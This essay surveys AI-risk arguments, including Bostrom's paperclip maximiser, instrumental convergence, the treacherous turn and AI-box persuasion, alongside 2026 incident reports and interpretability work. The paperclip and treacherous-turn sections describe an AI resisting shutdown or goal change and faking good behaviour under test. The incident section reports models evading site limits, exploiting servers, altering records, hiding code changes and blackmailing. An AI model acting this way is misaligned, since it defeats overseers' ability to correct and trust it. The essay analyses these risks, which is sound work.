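Garfinkel's objection to separating ability from goals is more practical. Even if any goal can go with any level of intelligence, in machine learning one training process shapes both, so engineers don't build the intelligence first and choose its goal afterwards. Machines have learned to recognise faces and fly helicopters, although nobody can write down exactly how to do either, and Garfinkel asks why they couldn't learn human preferences in the same way. A cleaning robot that smashed vases would be bad at its job, so its makers would have good reason to keep training it until it stopped.

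But someone can understand what people want without wanting it for them, as a good con man does. Garfinkel has largely been right about understanding, since language models can explain in detail why a request to "make everyone happy" doesn't mean drugging the population. It is much harder to establish whether training also makes them care about what people want.

### How a paperclip factory becomes dangerous

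Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligent machine that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom (2014), in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, gave a short version for his publisher's blog. Suppose the owner of a paperclip factory builds such a machine and asks it to increase production. At first it finds cheaper wire and fixes the delivery schedule. The trouble comes from what else would increase production:

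1. The machine will make more paperclips if it keeps running, so it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.
2. If its owner changed its goal to making staples, there would be fewer paperclips. So it has a reason to prevent that too.
3. More money, better technology and greater intelligence would all help it to make more paperclips.
4. Human bodies contain atoms that it could turn into paperclips.

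The machine never needs to hate anyone, and the first three steps would work just as well with a different goal, such as calculating digits of pi. This is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. Bostrom lists self-preservation, protection of one's goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources.

In the 2011 session, someone asked whether programmers could instil a neurosis in an AI, like the inhibition that stops adults from wetting themselves in public. Bostrom replied that people with a phobia would press a button to remove it if they could, and that a machine able to rewrite itself would have such a button. Its top-level goal would be different, because the machine would use that goal to decide whether to press the button.

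He also thought that an off-switch might not help. A superintelligent agent would expect people to try to use it and would take precautions. Bostrom wrote that other apes could in theory bash our skulls in when we encroach on their territory, and he doubted that an off-switch on the back of every human's neck would help them much.

Garfinkel doubts the step from "most possible goals would be dangerous" to "the goals we give an AI will probably be dangerous". He told Lempel and colleagues that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, but nobody expects to fly in one. The risk depends on whether the development process favours safe versions. This is a good objection to any argument that merely counts possible goals, but it means that safety depends on the training process favouring safe goals. That is harder to check than whether an aeroplane's windows are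 shut, because AI developers mostly have to infer a model's goals from its behaviour.

Some recent behaviour looks like a small-scale version of what Bostrom described. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts incidents into four kinds: Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round token or fee requirements to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web-fetching tool. Anthropic considers the impact minimal, but *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. In the last two kinds of incident, Claude treated a restriction as an obstacle to its task, as you would expect from instrumental convergence. But getting round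 a fee is much less serious than seizing a factory, and none of the four kinds involves resisting shutdown.

A more serious case came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on and some of the usual safeguards off. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

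In September Anthropic had published a similar analysis of other incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. Its researchers edited the transcript of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. The model still attacked, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. But the models in these incidents kept to their assigned exercises, never tried to hide their actions, and sometimes tried to stop the task.

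All this supports Bostrom's claim that a machine can do harm without ill will, by pursuing an ordinary task past the point where a decent person would stop. It is much weaker evidence that today's models have the stable, long-term goals that the paperclip example requires.

### Why good behaviour under test proves little

Bostrom's remaining worry is what he calls the treacherous turn. An AI might have a goal its makers would object to, and predict that they would retrain or delete it if they found out. Its best plan would be to behave well until they could no longer stop it. A safe AI would also behave well. If both are certain to pass a test, passing it is no evidence either way. Someone who thought before the test that there was a 20% chance the AI was dangerous should still think so afterwards.

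Danaher found this troubling. In a 2015 paper, *Why AI Doomsayers are Like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, he compared Bostrom's reasoning to a defence of belief in God. Sceptical theists say that apparently pointless suffering is no evidence against God, because humans can't expect to understand God's reasons. Bostrom similarly says that apparent friendliness is no evidence that a superintelligence is friendly. Critics of sceptical theism reply that if we accept this sort of doubt, we can't trust much of what we observe. Danaher thought the same might be true of Bostrom's argument, which would make it either absurd or an even stronger reason to worry.

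I think Bostrom can resist the absurd reading. A machine can fake good behaviour only if it knows it is being tested and can work out what the testers want, so tests of weaker systems still provide some evidence. Researchers can also examine a model's internals instead of relying on its behaviour.

Garfinkel makes the related point that clumsy deception should come before skilled deception. When Lempel and colleagues raised the argument that a superintelligent AI would know better than to give any warnings, he answered that less capable systems would give them first. He described a simulated robot gripper that had learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be handling the object.

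The warnings have come so far, as he expected. In case studies from the summer of 2026, Anthropic describes models altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human proxy. It had earlier found models resorting to blackmail in fictional scenarios, and has since reported substantial progress on those tests.

It is unclear what such progress means. Cotra writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. A warning helps only if developers fix the underlying problem, but a model that has learned to spot the tests would look much like one they had fixed.

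### Limiting what the machine can do, or shaping what it wants

Bostrom divides the possible answers to the control problem into two families. Capability control limits what a superintelligence can do. Motivation selection shapes what it wants, so that it wouldn't do harm even if it could. The book describes four methods in each:

| Family | Method | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Capability control | Boxing | Cut the machine off from the outside world |
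| Capability control | Incentives | Make cooperation the machine's best option |
| Capability control | Stunting | Restrict its intelligence or its information |
| Capability control | Tripwires | Watch for signs of danger and shut it down |
| Motivation selection | Direct specification | Write down the rules or goals it should follow |
| Motivation selection | Domesticity | Give it modest goals, such as only answering questions |
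| Motivation selection | Augmentation | Start with a mind that has decent motives, perhaps an emulated human, and make it more intelligent |
| Motivation selection | Indirect normativity | Give it a procedure for working out what to value |

Bostrom thought capability control could help only temporarily. A perfectly sealed box makes the machine useless, and any channel that lets people benefit from it also lets it influence them. In the 2011 session he pointed out that a machine able only to type slowly to a human gatekeeper might still persuade the gatekeeper to let it out. Yudkowsky had tried this as a role-playing game, with himself as the AI and volunteers as gatekeepers. Bostrom said that three of the five let him out, although most had been sure they wouldn't. Five games with secret tactics are weak evidence, but a superintelligence could be more persuasive than the human these gatekeepers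 faced.

That leaves motivation, where the obvious method also has hidden dangers. In an example that Brundage quotes, Armstrong observed that an AI told to keep people "safe and happy" might entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips. You could add rules against coffins and drips, but you would have to think of every loophole before the machine found it.

Indirect normativity is meant to avoid this. Instead of giving the machine a finished list of values, its designers give it an instruction such as "do what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more like the people we wish we were." This is roughly Yudkowsky's proposal, which Bostrom discusses at length. Indirect normativity is a form of motivation selection because whatever the procedure recommends is supposed to become the machine's goal. Bostrom likes it mainly because people have often been badly wrong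 about ethics, and anyone who wrote a final list today would probably make some of our current mistakes permanent.

But somebody still has to decide whose wishes count and what to do when they conflict, and then give the machine the goal of acting on those decisions. Brundage judged that Bostrom hadn't worked out any of the better solutions in enough detail for anyone to implement them soon.

Companies now use both families at once. Anthropic trains Claude to have good motives and has also built something very like a tripwire. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a testing environment, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a human.

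In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on Anthropic's report, notes that the previous rating was "very low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the new rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. According to Mowshowitz, they questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Anthropic had the right to veto their review, but it made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic also concedes in the report that its models' relevant abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale. If they did, a rating based on summer 2026 models would be a poor guide to the risk from the next ones.

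## The later interviews, 2022 to 2026

FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic, and more money than it managed to spend. In 2018 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy granted it £13.3 million, and the donation behind that grant was the largest Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had ever received. But FHI belonged to the faculty, which froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020. Sandberg recalls that it took 308 emails to get one small, already approved grant into FHI's account. He describes a "gradual suffocation" by bureaucracy, though a faculty administrator would probably describe it differently. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

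Armstrong had left by then. In March 2022 he was already answering questions online for Aligned AI, a start-up where his title was "head boffin". Bostrom founded a nonprofit, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, and became its principal researcher. Sandberg wrote FHI's final report, and Bostrom thanks him for comments on a 2026 paper.

### Armstrong on goals that stop making sense

In November 2022 Ford announced an interview with Armstrong. He planned to ask about opaque models, whose makers can see what the models do but not why, and about accidental misalignment, in which an AI ends up with a goal that nobody meant to give it. The announcement includes Ford's questions but not Armstrong's answers, and it is unclear whether Ford released a recording.

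Ford's most unusual question was about causal AI, which represents what causes what instead of just learning which things tend to occur together. Such a system might be easier to inspect. But if engineers understood which parts made it capable, they could leave out the rest and perhaps build an equally capable system with much less data and computing power. Ford wondered whether transparency might therefore make dangerous systems cheaper to build. His question doesn't show that Armstrong shared the worry.

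Armstrong explained his own approach that year to another interviewer, Daniel Filan, in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Concept extrapolation means extending an AI's learned concepts sensibly to situations unlike its training. His example goes like this:

1. An AI learns from pictures of people. Every smiling person has the word "happy" written on the picture, and every unsmiling person has the word "sad". The AI gets a reward for the happy pictures.
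2. The smile and the word always appear together, so the AI has no need to distinguish between them.
3. The AI then learns to change the text. It can write "happy" on a picture of someone who isn't smiling and collect the reward.
4. A system that could extrapolate concepts would notice that the smile and the word had come apart. It would work out two candidate goals, one for smiles and one for the word, instead of carrying on with whichever was easier.
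5. A person could then tell it which one was right.

Armstrong calls the third step "model splintering". The AI has learned something true about the world, and although nothing has gone wrong with its intelligence, its old goal no longer has a clear meaning.

The difficulty is knowing which candidates to consider. Armstrong described a task in which an AI learns to recognise pictures of two zeros, one above the other, and pictures of two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But each curve of each digit could also serve as a feature, so the AI could extend the concept in hundreds of ways. Armstrong's team found that extra unlabelled pictures could help. If the AI sees many pictures of a zero above a one, it can tell that the top and bottom digits vary separately and that this distinction matters.

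Armstrong knows that all this is a long way from human values. He told Filan that no theory shows that concept extrapolation must work for values, or that it must fail. His favourite encouraging example is the American founders, who wrote that "all men are created equal" but didn't let women vote. Women's suffrage follows fairly directly from their principle. However, people argued about that extension for more than a century, and those who opposed it also thought they understood the principle. An AI that had to extend "flourishing" to a world full of new technology might find several ways to do so and no agreement about which to choose.

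Still, the approach does address the problem behind Armstrong's old example of the coffins and heroin drips. An AI's makers would train it to notice when a goal had become ambiguous, instead of trying to list every loophole. In *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, Armstrong quotes the company's belief that solving this would be "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment". It seems plausible that a solution is necessary, but much harder to accept that it is almost sufficient, because an AI could work out exactly what its makers meant and still not care.

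### Are models becoming easier to read?

Opacity is a more urgent problem in 2026 than it was when Ford announced his questions. For a while, developers could partly get around it by reading the reasoning that language models wrote out before answering. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) warns that reading the reasoning may become less useful as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey works at Anthropic on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

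Lindsey's team used to aim to fully understand how neural networks work. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains.

One of the newer tools translates a model's internal activity into English. For *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe a list of numbers from inside the model, and another to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must contain a lot of the original information. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the tool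 to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true explanations, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

Some researchers are more hopeful about understanding networks completely. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one well-known image model were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the network's design, with no change in its size or training data.

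The answer to Ford's question about cheap dangerous systems depends partly on who is right. A translator outside a model helps people monitor it, but probably does little to make the next model cheaper. If engineers understand every part of a network, they may well learn how to build a smaller one.

### Bostrom on a world with no problems left

Ford's second interview with Bostrom appeared in 2025, more than a decade after the first. According to the description reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *Nick Bostrom — From Superintelligence to Deep Utopia* (2025), Ford wanted to move from discussing how to avoid catastrophe to asking what people would do afterwards.

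Bostrom's 2014 book was about what might happen if AI goes wrong. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he supposes that it goes right, machines do all the useful work, and people can change their own bodies and minds as they like. He calls this a "solved world" and asks what would give life meaning in it.

Job loss is only the first part of the problem. Today, a rich person who doesn't need to work still has a reason to go to the gym, because nobody else can exercise for him. If a pill made him just as fit, that reason would disappear. Ford's description uses the phrase "deeply redundant" for people in this position.

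One reply is that people already enjoy doing things that machines do better, such as chess, which is still popular decades after Deep Blue. This is a good reply for games, where the difficulty is part of the point, but it is less comforting for someone whose life has meaning because other people need her.

### Norms from the rest of the universe

Ford also published a transcript in which Bostrom discusses overlapping norms. Most people live under several sets of norms. A tenant in Oxford, for example, has to consider her housemates, the city council and national law, and the wider rules usually leave room for the narrower ones. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence might be in a similar position, and that a humble, cooperative AI would be more likely to respect such norms than a hard utility maximiser, which scores every outcome and always pursues the one with the highest score.

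That is plausible because the paperclip machine would keep an agreement only as long as doing so produced more paperclips, whereas an AI that gave some weight to other people's norms for their own sake would have a reason to keep the agreement even when breaking it would better serve its other goals.

The widest norms Bostrom has in mind come from what he calls the cosmic host. He set out the idea in a 2024 paper, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*. In outline, the argument is:

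1. Reality is probably big enough to contain beings far more powerful than we are. They might be alien civilisations, superintelligences that others have built, people running a simulation that we live in, or a god.
2. The preferences of these beings, or the agreements between them, may amount to norms that apply very widely.
3. We have reasons to respect those norms. It would be prudent, since the beings might be able to affect us, and it would also be arrogant for newcomers to assume that only their own values count.
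4. So we should try to build a superintelligence that would be a good member of this larger community, and not one that serves human wishes at any cost.

The first premise is reasonable if the universe is very large. The second is the weakest, because civilisations too far apart to exchange signals could agree on norms only if each could predict what the others would accept, and there may be no single set of norms that they would all predict. We also have no evidence about what the norms require. The host might want us to build superintelligence quickly, slowly, or never. Pascal's argument for believing in God has the same problem, since there are many possible gods who want different things.

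Bostrom's best defence is that we don't need to know the norms ourselves if we can build an AI humble enough to discover and respect them. This is close to indirect normativity, his earlier proposal to give an AI a procedure for working out what to value. But the version he discussed most in 2014 started with what humanity would want. The cosmic host could want something else, so an AI that deferred to it might refuse to do what its makers intended. Its makers would find it very hard to tell whether the AI had discovered a real norm or had stopped obeying them. A humble AI would presumably also give human wishes a lot of weight, but his proposal makes the control problem harder to define and does little to solve it.

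### When is superintelligence worth the risk?

In his next big paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) sets aside aliens and simulations. He calls such matters "arcane" and says they are important but would obscure some simpler points. He compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, where the patient might die on the operating table but will die a little later without the operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could cure the diseases that kill most of them, including ageing.

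His simplest calculation uses two numbers. People alive today have an average of about 40 years left. If they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for ever, they would have about 1,400. Suppose that launching superintelligence now has a probability *x* of killing everyone. It increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. The answer depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the highest acceptable risk would fall to about 33%.

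Another option besides now or never is to wait, which gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. If the risk is 20% today and everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year (a life expectancy of 40 years), waiting a year is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by about 2 percentage points. However, a constant death rate overstates how many people would die during a short wait, because most people alive now aren't old. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day means that less than 1% of people die each year, so a cut of about 0.6 percentage points would be enough.

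In Bostrom's models, the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. Very fast safety progress favours an earlier launch because a short wait is enough, and so does very slow progress, because waiting achieves little. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

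Everything here assumes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom has often argued from an impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might live in the future. In a 2003 paper he argued that, on a utilitarian version of that view, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. *Superintelligence* ends by calling the reduction of existential risk "our principal moral priority", at least from an impersonal and secular perspective. The two positions are consistent because he is answering different questions, but the answers differ so much that the choice of view matters more than any number in the models.

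In a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that he had planned an impersonal analysis too, but that it "might never get done". A LessWrong commenter defends the paper's narrower approach as one party in a "moral parliament", in which each plausible ethical view gets some votes. That is a fair reason to write the paper, but policy shouldn't rest on one ethical view.

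Other readers took it as a recommendation. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised its message in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, as "so we should go for it". Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls it an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. That is a little harsh, because waiting for years is sometimes the best choice in the paper's models. But the surgery analogy does leave out the important question of consent. A heart patient decides for himself, whereas a company that launched a superintelligence would be deciding for eight billion people, most of whom had never agreed to it.

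### Sandberg on aliens, minds and the cyborg Leviathan

Bostrom's idea of a cosmic host depends on advanced civilisations being able to reach some kind of agreement. Liu Cixin imagines the opposite in *The Dark Forest*, the second of his Three-Body Problem novels. In the book, no civilisation can be sure that another is peaceful, and a weak one may become dangerous before anyone notices. The safest policy is therefore to destroy any neighbour you find and keep quiet yourself.

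Sandberg discussed the novels' ideas on a panel with Robin Hanson and Joscha Bach. Ford moderated it with James Hughes of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The date of the recording is uncertain. In *The 3 Body Problem Explored*, Ford lists the questions they discussed, including whether competition or coordination will dominate the future and whether attack or defence will have the advantage. He also asks whether storytellers keep superintelligence offstage because a familiar world is easier to follow.

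The dark forest argument depends on attack having the advantage. If a civilisation could spread over many star systems and survive a first strike, attacking it would only make an enemy. Ford's list doesn't record who took which side, but in a 2018 paper Sandberg and two FHI colleagues argued that we have a substantial chance of being alone in the observable universe. If we are alone, we don't need to suppose that aliens are hiding out of fear to explain why we haven't heard from any.

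Sandberg and Bach talked again for about two hours in a video that Ford posted in March 2026. Lifeboat Foundation's *Joscha Bach & Anders Sandberg — AI, Consciousness and the Cyborg Leviathan* reproduces Ford's chapter headings. Several of the headings are conclusions, but none includes a speaker's name, so they can't be attributed to either man.

The conversation starts with consciousness. One heading reads that minds "are not states — they are processes", and another that epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness has no effects, undermines itself. If that view were true, your pain would play no part in your saying that you were in pain, and it would be odd to treat what people say as evidence of what they feel. According to the same heading, taking causation seriously favours functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system. If functionalism is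 right, a machine with the right organisation could be conscious, whatever it is made of.

Functionalism would strengthen Sandberg's earlier case for treating a virtual mouse as though it might suffer, because a faithful emulation copies the relevant organisation. It would give less support for treating a language model the same way, because the model can imitate how people talk about pain without copying the processes that cause it. Sandberg's argument was based on uncertainty, however, and didn't depend on functionalism.

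Later headings cover whether an AI needs feelings to be motivated by morality as well as to understand it, and whether it could become more moral than people. According to one, pluralism, the view that many sets of values are reasonable, still leaves "moral collisions" unresolved. For example, two communities may each have a defensible view about how to treat conscious machines, but if they share a computer network they will need a common rule.

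The Leviathan of the title comes from Thomas Hobbes, who pictured the state as a giant made of its citizens. A cyborg Leviathan would include machines as well. Companies and governments already do things that no single member decided to do, and AI could make such groups much better at acting as one agent. The last heading is about the extreme case, whether superintelligences will merge into a "cosmic singleton", a single agent in charge of everything. A singleton would have no rival to attack it and nobody outside it to correct its mistakes.
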